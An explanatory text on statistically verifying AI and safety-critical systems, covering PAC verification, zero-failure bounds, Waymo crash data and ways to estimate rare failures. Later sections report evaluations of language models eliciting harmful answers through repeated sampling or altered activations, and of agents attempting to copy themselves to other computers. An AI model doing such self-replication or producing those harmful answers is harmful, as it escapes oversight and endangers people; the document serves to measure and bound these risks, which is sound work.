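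If the verifier knows that some rule in the class makes no errors, it only has to test the proposed rule, and the number of test cases it needs doesn't depend on how complicated the class is. Without that knowledge, a loss of 15% might be close to the best in the class or far from it. A cryptographic proof that the seller ran the training program correctly wouldn't show which, because correct training on skewed data can still produce a bad model.

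Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple class of rules, each of which predicts that a patient needs treatment if a blood marker is at or above some threshold. The prover sends its rule and two marker levels, a and b, with a no higher than b. It claims that a share ℓ of all patients have a marker below a and need treatment, and that another share ℓ have a marker at or above b and don't need it. A threshold at or below a misclassifies the whole second group, and a threshold above a misclassifies the whole first group. Every threshold therefore has a loss of at least ℓ, and the verifier can check both shares on its own sample.

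Suppose the prover's rule misclassifies 20% of 10,000 sampled patients, and each group makes up 12% of the sample. Dividing δ = 0.05 among the three estimates gives each a Hoeffding margin of 0.014. The rule's loss is then at most 0.214 and the best loss is at least 0.106, so the gap is at most about 0.11. The prover can't cheat by choosing misleading levels, because poor choices only shrink the groups and loosen the bound on the gap. Even an honest prover may be able to prove a lower bound of only half the best loss, so the protocol guarantees a loss of at most twice the best loss plus ε.

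For a single threshold, verification needs as many cases as learning. It needs fewer when there are d separate thresholds, for example one for each of d types of patient. The prover then sends d pairs of levels and the share of patients in each group. Estimating every share separately would take a number of cases roughly proportional to d, but the verifier only needs to check whether the claimed shares are right as a whole, which a standard statistical test can do with about √d cases. Learning the thresholds takes about d cases, even if the learner is also allowed twice the best loss.

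The saving isn't available for every class. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class for which verification takes as many cases as learning, apart from a logarithmic factor. Shafer and Saachi Mutreja later proved, according to Shafer's summary, that no class allows more than a square-root saving. Ignoring constants, learning takes d/ε² cases and verification takes at least √d/ε², where d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. The best known protocol for a suitable class takes √d/ε^2.5. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, learning takes 1,000,000 cases, verification takes at least 10,000, and the known protocol takes about 32,000.

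A prover can also help when a learning problem seems to require choosing cases and asking for their labels, but the verifier has only random labelled cases. In another protocol by Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier asks the prover for the labels it needs and mixes in cases whose labels it already knows. A prover who lies often enough to affect the result will probably mislabel one of the known cases. The protocol assumes that every possible combination of inputs is equally likely.

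Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, reduced the number of cases needed under the same assumption. For rules that depend on only k of the recorded features, their verifier needs a number of cases proportional to 2^k, however many features are recorded. They also proved that a constant number of labelled cases is enough for any class if the honest prover has unlimited computing power. A real seller doesn't have that power, and the count excludes unlabelled cases.

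Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, give a more general explanation of such savings. They connect PAC verification to testing whether a sample matches a claimed distribution, counting only differences that a limited class of rules could detect. They use this connection to derive a protocol that works for any distribution of patients and handles rules made of several separate boxes, such as "aged 40 to 60 with a marker between 2 and 3, or aged 70 to 80 with a marker between 5 and 6".

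These protocols verify predictions. *Protocols for Verifying Smooth Strategies in Bandits and Games* (Christ, Reichman and Shafer, 2025) applies the idea to policies that choose among many actions. It shows how to verify that a policy is close to optimal with fewer trials than learning would take, and the number of trials grows more slowly than the number of actions. The policy must be *smooth*, meaning that it never gives any one action too much probability. Some restriction like this is to be expected, because if one of 10,000 treatments were far better than the rest, a verifier who tried 100 at random would miss it 99% of the time.

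None of these protocols covers the class of all policies that a large neural network could represent. *PAC verification* also requires a prover who can supply evidence about the whole class, and the seller of a finished model may not have that evidence. In *Refereed Learning* (2025), untrusted provers instead help to evaluate a given opaque model without knowing how its developer trained it.

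## Bounding failures the sample did not contain

A policy can be close to the best available and still cause a disaster once in 100,000 cases. A test of 1,000 cases will almost always contain no such disaster, so the verifier has to calculate how common disasters could be without having seen one. Ruling out rare failures this way takes a very large number of tests.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose 200 of the clinic's 1,000 test patients didn't recover, but the treatment killed none of them. Let p be the probability that a recommended treatment kills a patient. If cases are independent, the probability of seeing no deaths in 1,000 cases is (1 − p)^1,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.003. Any larger p would make zero deaths even less likely, so the verifier can report with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.3%.

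For n trials without a failure, the upper bound is the value of p at which (1 − p)^n = δ. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is approximately

ln(1/δ) / n.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The Clopper-Pearson method gives this result when there are no failures.

| Failure probability to establish | Clean trials at 95% confidence | Clean trials at 99% confidence |
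|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

The last row corresponds to aviation's limit for critical functions, one failure in a billion hours. If each trial is an hour of operation, 3 billion trials would take a single machine about 342,000 years. Hoeffding's inequality would require far more trials, because the number it requires grows with 1/p² instead of 1/p. To bound the failure rate at one in a million, it requires about 1.5 trillion trials without a failure.

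Even a good system can easily fail such a test. If the limit is one failure in a million and the true rate is half that, the system has only a 22% chance of getting through 3 million trials without a failure. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a failure rate about 58 times lower than the limit.

Allowing a few failures makes the test longer but less likely to reject a good system. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n after one failure in n trials, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three. A verifier who plans 6.3 million trials and tolerates two failures will pass a system whose failure rate is one-tenth of the limit 97% of the time, compared with 74% for a test of 3 million trials that allows no failures. As with any Clopper-Pearson bound, the verifier must fix the number of trials beforehand.

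### An average that hides a disaster

Suppose a trading policy gains 1 unit in almost every case but loses a million units once in 100,000 cases. Its true average is about 1 − 1,000,000/100,000 = −9 units per case. A test of 10,000 cases contains no loss with probability 0.99999^10,000, about 0.90. When this happens, the verifier has 10,000 scores of 1 and reports an average of +1.

Confidence bounds don't help if the verifier wrongly assumes that scores lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a lower bound of 0.988, and a normal approximation gives exactly 1 because the scores in the sample don't vary. Hoeffding's inequality is still correct, but the verifier applied it with a worst possible score of 0 instead of −1,000,000. With the correct range, Hoeffding's bound is about −12,200, which is valid but too low to be useful.

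The verifier can do better by bounding how often the loss occurs. After 10,000 clean cases, the probability of a loss is at most 0.0003. If a gain of 1 and a loss of a million are the only possible results, the average is at least 1 − 0.0003 × 1,000,000, or about −299. To show that the policy at least breaks even, the verifier would need about 3 million clean cases. This policy would produce about 30 losses in a test that long, so the verifier would discover the problem.

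Limiting the damage is often more practical than testing for longer. If the broker reliably closed every position before it lost more than 1,000 units, the same 10,000 clean cases would give a lower bound of about 0.70. The certificate would then depend on the broker's safeguard, which the verifier would have to check separately.

### The risk over a whole deployment

A small risk per case can become a large one when many people use a policy. If each case fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N cases is

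1 − (1 − p)^N.

If an adviser kills one patient in a million, a clinic with 10,000 patients has a 1% chance of seeing any deaths from its advice. A service that gives the same advice 100 million times a year would cause about 100 deaths in that year, on average.

The zero-failure rule also bounds the risk over a whole deployment. After n clean trials, the chance of at least one failure in the next N cases is at most 1 − δ^(N/n), with confidence 1 − δ. For the clinic, which had no deaths in 1,000 test cases, the bound on the chance of at least one death is 26% over the next 100 patients and 95% over the next 1,000. A clean test as long as the deployment therefore gives almost no assurance, because it can't show that the risk is much lower than the bound, even if it is.

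Suppose the clinic wants at most a 1% chance of any death among its next 10,000 patients. The risk per patient must then be no more than about one in a million. Establishing that at 95% confidence takes 3 million trials without a death, about 300 times the number of patients in the deployment.

These figures assume that failures occur independently. If a software update could make the adviser harm every patient on the same day, testing many patients before the update would provide little evidence about that risk. The verifier would have to count updates rather than patients, and a year of testing might include only a few updates.

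### Two arguments from 1993

Engineers who certify aircraft software face the same arithmetic at much lower failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued against relying on tests. They considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, one copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years. Keeping the chances of wrongly accepting or rejecting the system low would require three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

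They also converted the mission requirement into a limit for each input. A flight controller that processes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in ten hours, so the probability of failure on each input can be at most 2.8 × 10^−15.

Developers had hoped to avoid such long tests by using a *reliability growth model*, which extrapolates from how much the failure rate falls as they remove each bug. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

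Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each failed independently once in 10,000 hours, two would fail together in only about 3 of every 100 million hours. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Testing whether a particular set of versions fails together rarely enough takes about as long as testing a single program for the same reliability.

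The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also published in 1993. If someone initially considers all failure rates equally likely, then after a system runs for t hours without failing, they should give it a 50% chance of surviving another t hours. For the clinic, 1,000 patients without a death would mean a 50% chance of no deaths among the next 1,000 and a 9% chance of none among the next 10,000. A 50% chance of surviving a billion hours would require a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

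A person with good reasons to trust the design can start from a more favourable belief. But Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a test of practical length adds little when the target failure rate is extremely low. To end up confident of a rate of one failure per billion hours, the person must have been nearly that confident beforehand, and the test can't justify that earlier confidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

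Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act rarely but run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard would take about 1.3 years. Many AI advisers answer questions quickly and can run as thousands of copies, so they can usually produce enough answers to test. The difficulty is finding out whether each answer was right, which may take a moment for a mathematical answer but requires a patient and perhaps a month for a treatment.

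The 1993 arguments concern what ordinary testing alone can establish. Verifiers can sometimes run fewer tests by concentrating them on dangerous situations, but this requires additional knowledge or assumptions about how the system fails.

### The miles needed to compare deaths

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile counts as a trial, the zero-failure rule requires 3.0 / (1.09 × 10^−8), or 275 million miles without a death, for 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously in six years.

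The requirement grows quickly once deaths occur. One death raises it to about 435 million miles and two raise it to 578 million. If the fleet's death rate matched the human rate, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same 100 cars. If the fleet were 20% safer than human drivers, it would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of a result showing that it was safer by any amount.

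Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't demonstrate safety by test-driving before they sold rides to the public. To accumulate enough miles, they have to put the cars into service, which exposes passengers and other road users to the risk being measured. Even then, it can be slow. The safety researcher Philip Koopman did a similar calculation in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, when Waymo's driverless taxis were giving 50,000 paid rides a week. At five miles a ride, they would take more than 20 years to cover the 300 million death-free miles needed to show an average of 100 million miles between fatal crashes.

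### Waymo's record on injuries and deaths

The service grew much faster than that. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. It adjusts the human rates for where its cars drive, and for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

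| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The result for serious injuries rests on few crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, and Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had three. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles give a 95% upper bound of 0.029 per million miles. If the human rate is accurate, this bound puts Waymo's rate at least 86% lower. Three crashes are enough to show a difference here because human drivers would have had so many more.

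Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. Other records show that at least two of the three serious crashes were fatal. In January 2025 a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. The television reporter Bigad Shaban called it the first fatal collision in the United States to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

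In September 2025 a motorcyclist died in Tempe, near Phoenix. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Waymo's account to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. The Waymo car was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian when the motorcycle hit it from behind. The rider fell into the road, where another car struck him and drove away.

Of the three serious crashes in Waymo's figures, two happened in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes one of them, an October 2024 crash in San Francisco that caused a serious injury. The other two are the fatal crashes. The count could still rise, because Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" in this category until it obtains the police report.

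Waymo's record of two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, below the human rate of 1.09. But the 95% upper bound is 2.3 per 100 million, about twice the human rate. At the human rate, a fleet would average about three deaths over this distance and would have two or fewer 43% of the time. The record is therefore compatible with Waymo's cars having a much lower fatal crash rate than human drivers, about the same rate, or a somewhat higher one.

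The comparison is also slightly unfair to Waymo, because the human death rate uses the miles driven by every car, while Waymo's count includes any fatal crash involving one of its cars. If two human drivers who have each driven 100 miles collide, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, and multiplying the human rate by 1.8 gives about 2.0 per 100 million miles. That is still below Waymo's upper bound, so the conclusion doesn't change.

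Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* describes the Tempe death as apparently not Waymo's fault, and the empty car in San Francisco was standing still when the speeding vehicle hit the line. Excluding these deaths would leave none and give an upper bound of 1.10 per 100 million, just above the human rate. But excluding them only from Waymo's record would bias the comparison, because the human rate includes deaths in which the driver was blameless. A fair comparison would need the rate of deaths that human drivers cause, measured by the same standard of fault.

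A 95% reduction in serious injuries does not imply a similar reduction in deaths. If Waymo had cut fatal crashes by 95%, the probability of two or more by now would be only about 1% to 3%, depending on the human rate used. Two crashes are too few to establish that the reduction is smaller, but they don't support a reduction of 95%. Without another fatal crash, Waymo could show a death rate below 1.09 after 578 million miles. If fatal crashes continued at the present rate, it would need about 2 billion miles to have an even chance of showing this.

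The record also averages performance over many versions of the software, weighted by how far each one drove, and a new version could be better or worse. Waymo says it assesses each release separately before deployment and uses the crash record as a check afterwards. The miles come from particular cities and mostly familiar roads, so they don't certify driving in new conditions.

### An independent count of crashes

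Waymo publishes the underlying data, but it chose the method for its own comparison. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, did a separate analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which started with every crash report that driverless-car companies filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024.

The main difficulty was that companies had to report minor contacts that few people would report to the police, such as scraping the underside of a car while entering a parking lot. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that weren't crashes, happened off public roads or occurred under manual control. For each of the remaining 736, they judged from the written description whether a reasonable person would have called the police. At least two of the three researchers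 had to agree, and they settled disputes by discussion. They classed 22% of the crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, including 64 that involved Waymo cars with no driver.

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Allowing for chance in the number of Waymo crashes, the reduction is at least 61% at 95% confidence. Waymo's cars also had 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the company's own figure. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often.

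In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rates were 76% lower than those of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. San Francisco's smaller reduction may come partly from the comparison. IIHS used human crash rates for the whole urban area, whereas Waymo's own analysis gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most and people crash more often. Even so, differences like these mean that an average across cities can mislead a regulator responsible for only one of them.

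Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that the coding of the reports was subjective. But at the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 reportable crashes, so the researchers would have had to overlook about 139 to explain the difference. A few doubtful judgments couldn't account for the overall result, though they could easily reverse the result for Austin. The analysis also relies on Waymo's own mileage figures and excludes freeways, where its driverless cars did not operate during the study.

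The companies reported no fatal crashes in those years. For Waymo's 50 million miles, the zero-failure rule gives an upper bound of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. The data show a clear reduction in ordinary crashes, but they are too limited to show whether the death rate is lower than the human rate.

Teoh and colleagues consider their method unsustainable as fleets grow, because people have to read every report. They also couldn't calculate crash rates for Cruise, Zoox or the other companies in the database. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo had published enough mileage data for a comparison.

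## Reducing the tests that rare failures demand

The zero-failure rule requires about 3 billion clean trials for a one-in-a-billion bound because it uses only the test record. A verifier who also knows something about the system's design, or about where and how it fails, often needs far fewer. Each reduction depends on an added assumption, and the bound can be badly wrong if that assumption is false.

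### Engineering evidence as a prior belief

Developers of driverless cars have some evidence of safety before road tests begin. They have run simulations, and many cars have a simple backup system for stopping safely, which engineers can check far more thoroughly than a neural network. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the road test results. It starts from a *prior distribution*, the probability assumed for each possible failure rate before the test. But hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution over rates near one in a hundred million, and when a test contains few failures or none, arbitrary details of the prior can determine the conclusion.

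In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a few beliefs and uses whichever prior distribution consistent with them gives the least favourable conclusion. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to the RAND question of how many miles without a death would show that driverless cars are at least as safe as human drivers. Let p be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and let g be the developer's goal, one-hundredth of that rate. Before the road test, the assessor believes with probability θ that the cars meet the goal.

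For a clean record, the least favourable prior has only two points. It puts probability θ exactly at g, although the cars might be even safer, and the rest just above p, where unsafe cars are hardest to detect. After n clean miles, the probability that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers is then

θe^(−gn) / [θe^(−gn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (p − g).

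| Belief beforehand that the cars meet the goal | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The zero-failure rule requires 275 million miles. The method needs fewer miles only if the assessor is at least about 50% sure beforehand that the cars already meet the goal of being a hundred times safer than human drivers. Reducing the requirement to 69 million miles takes 90% prior confidence in that goal. An assessor with that confidence is also at least 90% sure that the cars are as safe as human drivers, and the 69 million miles only raise this from 90% to 95%. Confirming the goal itself by the zero-failure rule would take about 27 billion miles without a failure.

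The 95% is also a degree of belief here, and it doesn't limit how often the procedure passes unsafe cars. If assessors are too optimistic beforehand, they may approve unsafe cars much more than 5% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the initial belief on history, such as how many similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to have no safety faults. This is easier for a braking circuit than for a new kind of AI model with few comparable predecessors.

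Lorenzo Strigini, who helped develop the method, defends the use of such evidence in a message that the software researcher Derek Jones (2025) reproduces in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Strigini considers it unrealistic to judge a car by its mileage alone, because nobody would develop one without precautions that justify some confidence before it runs. Strict testing ignores this evidence, but Strigini still holds, as in his 1993 paper with Littlewood, that confidence after the test depends heavily on confidence before it. A verifier who can't assess the engineering has to rely on the judgment of someone who can.

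A single death during testing greatly increases the mileage required. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a death rate below 10^−15 per mile, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. Once a death occurs, the least favourable prior assigns this minimum rate to cars that meet the goal, so the death is strong evidence that the tested cars don't meet it. By their formula, an assessor who was 90% sure beforehand that the cars met the goal would now need about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million under the ordinary method. If the assumed minimum were 10^−12, the requirement would be about 920 million.

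New software also weakens the evidence. An assessor who is certain that a new version is no worse than the old one can count the old version's 69 million miles in full. An assessor who is 99% sure needs another 19 million clean miles from the new version, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million.

The least favourable prior for one claim may be too optimistic for another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out the least favourable prior for the claim that a program will handle its next m tasks without failing. An assessor who considers all failure probabilities equally likely needs to see 4,602 tasks completed without failure to be 99% sure that the next 46 will be too. If the assessor specifies only how likely the failure probability is to fall in each of three ranges, using values that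 agree with that prior, the number rises to 46,861. The tenfold difference comes entirely from details of the full prior that the assessor may be unable to defend. With some sets of beliefs, one failure makes the claim impossible to establish, however many successes follow.

These calculations assume independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the approach to assessors who doubt that assumption. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can change the conclusion substantially.

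### Proving most inputs safe

If engineers can prove that a program handles certain inputs correctly, the verifier only has to test the others. DiSE, the tool presented in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026), uses an automated solver to find regions of inputs on which a program always behaves correctly or always fails, and it samples inputs from the regions that the solver can't settle.

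Suppose the solver proves the program correct on all inputs except a share w. The overall failure rate is then w times the failure rate within the unproved region. To show that the overall rate is at most τ with 95% confidence, the verifier needs about

3w / τ

clean runs, all drawn from that region. For a one-in-a-billion claim, the numbers are as follows.

| Share of inputs without a proof | Clean runs needed |
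|---|---|
| All | 3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0 |

The calculation assumes that the verifier knows exactly how often each input occurs in use. If unproved inputs are ten times as common as expected, the same 3 million clean runs support a bound of only one failure in 100 million. The inputs within the unproved region must also occur in the expected proportions, or the sample may contain few of the inputs that matter most.

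DiSE also needs programs that a solver can analyse. Ray and Thakkar could evaluate only 126 of 601 benchmark programs. They excluded 158 because the tool didn't support features such as pointers and decimal numbers, and 147 because the analysis took too long. DiSE found the exact failure rate for 59 of the 126. It helped most when failures were rare. In one test it reached a verdict after about 520 runs, while ordinary sampling had not reached one after 200,000. For events more common than about 1%, ordinary sampling was more efficient.

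A large neural network is far beyond this tool. The approach could still help with an AI adviser if a simple program checks each recommendation before anyone acts on it, for example by blocking any dose above a fixed limit. A proof about the checker would cover overdoses whatever the adviser recommends, but not other harms that the checker doesn't look for.

### Sampling where failures are likely

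A verifier who knows which cases are dangerous can test them more often than they occur, then correct for the oversampling. Suppose one patient in 10,000 has a certain allergy, and a clinic's adviser recommends a fatal drug to 10% of these patients and to nobody else. It then makes a fatal recommendation in one case in 100,000. Specialists can recognise such a recommendation on paper, so no patient has to follow it, but a test on 1,000 randomly chosen cases would have a 99% chance of including none.

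The verifier instead tests 500 patients with the allergy and 500 without it. About 50 of the allergic patients get the fatal recommendation. Allergic patients make up half the test but only 0.0001 of the population, so each has an importance weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated rate of fatal recommendations is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 100,000, which is correct. Its standard error is about 13% of the estimate, and ordinary sampling would need roughly 5.6 million cases to be as precise. This method, *importance sampling*, uses the same kind of weights as off-policy evaluation, except that the verifier can choose which cases to collect.

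The estimate can be far too low if there is an unknown second danger. Suppose the adviser also recommends a fatal combination of drugs to one in 1,000 of the patients without the allergy. The true rate is then about 100 times the estimate above. But a sample of 500 such patients has a 61% chance of including none of these recommendations, in which case the verifier will again report about one in 100,000. The method is still unbiased, because each such case that appears adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, but this doesn't help a verifier who runs the test only once.

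A strict bound would reveal the problem, because under the zero-failure rule, 500 clean cases show only that the failure rate among patients without the allergy is at most 0.6%. This is a weaker bound than the 0.3% for all patients that 1,000 clean cases chosen at random would give. Importance sampling can measure a known danger precisely, but the verifier needs other evidence that the remaining cases are safe before certifying a low overall rate.

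An evaluator can make a language model's failures more common by altering the model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) adjust a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They collect answers from the altered model and correct for the change with importance weights. They can also mix some of the original model's word probabilities into the altered model's to ensure that the two distributions overlap.

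In tests on 313 harmful requests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. Such probabilities matter because testing only one answer per request can make a model look much safer than it is. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. With 10,000 random attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The evaluator needs access to the model's probabilities and internal activations, which the vendor of a sealed system wouldn't provide.

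An altered model may also misbehave in different ways from the original. To check for this, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, collected a billion answers from a small language model, enough to show what its rare behaviours look like. They then tried several ways of producing those behaviours with less computation, including the method that Angell and colleagues use. None both saved computation and stayed faithful to the original. Xun and colleagues also warn that a method's samples can miss kinds of misbehaviour that it rarely produces, so an evaluator who looks only at those samples may not notice that anything is missing.

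### Splitting a rare event into stages

Some failures develop gradually, which lets an evaluator estimate a small probability as a product of larger ones. Suppose a simulated car comes within ten metres of a pedestrian in 1% of trips. In 1% of those cases it comes within three metres, and 1% of those end in a collision. The probability of a collision is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

*Splitting* estimates each factor separately. The evaluator simulates 10,000 trips and saves the roughly 100 that come within ten metres. It starts 10,000 new simulations from those saved moments, with fresh random events, then another 10,000 from the moments when those simulations come within three metres. If the runs within each stage are close to independent, these 30,000 simulations estimate the collision rate about as precisely as 34 million complete trips would.

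The saved moments have to represent all the ways a collision can develop. Suppose one in 1,000 approaches within ten metres is at high speed, and every high-speed approach ends in a collision. These approaches would cause ten collisions per million trips, ten times as many as all the others. But the first 100 saved moments will include no high-speed approach about 90% of the time. The later simulations will then nearly always start from slow approaches, however many the evaluator runs, and the estimate will stay near one in a million.

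*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used splitting to estimate how often small language models produce a particular word or symbol, with probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Importance sampling over possible input texts often found no text that triggered the output, so it gave an estimate of zero. Their version of splitting avoids this by searching among the model's internal activations. However, it assumes that those activations follow a fitted distribution, and its theoretical guarantee holds only as far as that distribution is accurate.

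Splitting and importance sampling usually produce an estimate or an approximate interval, and an estimate of zero from either method is not an upper bound. Ray and Thakkar point out that a certificate also needs a bound that is valid for the number of samples used. For importance sampling, they obtain one by limiting the weights.

### Testing each step of a task

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often divide a task into steps, such as those an AI agent could take to set up a copy of itself on another computer. They prepare the starting conditions for each step and let the agent attempt it several times. The agent's success is the harmful event here, so a clean record means that every attempt failed.

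*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what such a record implies about an agent that can keep trying. Suppose a task has four steps and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If it had the same chance q of passing every step, the probability of 40 failures would be (1 − q)^40. This falls to 2.5% when q is 0.088, so at 97.5% confidence the chance of passing all four steps in a row is at most 0.088^4, or about 0.00006. The bound also holds if the chances differ between steps. Establishing the same bound by testing the whole task would take about 61,000 failed attempts.

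The risk over many attempts depends on what happens after a failure. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. Among B attempts at single steps, such a run can end in B − 3 places, so the chance of completing the task is at most

(B − 3) × 0.088^4.

This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer-assisted calculation extends the limit to 185.

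If the agent keeps its progress after each failure, it needs only four successes across all its attempts. The same record then supports a 1% risk bound for only ten attempts. A developer who tests an agent without saved progress and then deploys it with memory or automatic backups could therefore be relying on the wrong bound.

Both limits assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a step in use than when tested from the prepared situation, whatever has happened before. The test doesn't check this. An agent that reaches the third step by itself may have learned something that the prepared situation leaves out, and it may improve as it keeps trying. The limits also assume that the agent can't skip a step or reach the goal by another route.

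A hidden common cause can make the bound wrong even if the test measures every step accurately. Suppose the agent discovers a general trick in 8.8% of its sessions and then passes every step. Testing each step separately in fresh sessions would show an 8.8% chance of success per step, which suggests the agent would pass four steps in a row about 0.006% of the time. In fact, it would complete the task in 8.8% of sessions.

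Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues illustrate their method with a published record of two Gemini 1.0 models that failed all 40 attempts. They say the calculation depends on these assumptions, and cite earlier work that found step-by-step estimates can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

A language model may answer every test query safely and still fail once millions of people use it. Its probability of answering a given query badly is usually above zero and varies greatly between queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this probability for each test query, then use the highest estimates to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

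They convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory describes the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, it implies that the share of queries with a score above ψ eventually falls exponentially as ψ increases. If ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then

ln(1/n) = aψ(n) + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. Along this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln(1/p) by the same factor.

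Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a probability p of a bad answer above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. ln(1/p) then falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold step, it reaches 6.1 for one query in 10,000 and 4.1 for one in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. The developer would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce a bad answer about once in every 60 attempts, even if the test contained no bad answers.

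In experiments on misuse, forecasts for 90,000 queries based on a test of 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Forecasts for the worst query were that close 72% of the time across all test and deployment sizes. The method underestimated the worst query's probability 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries underestimated it 72% of the time.

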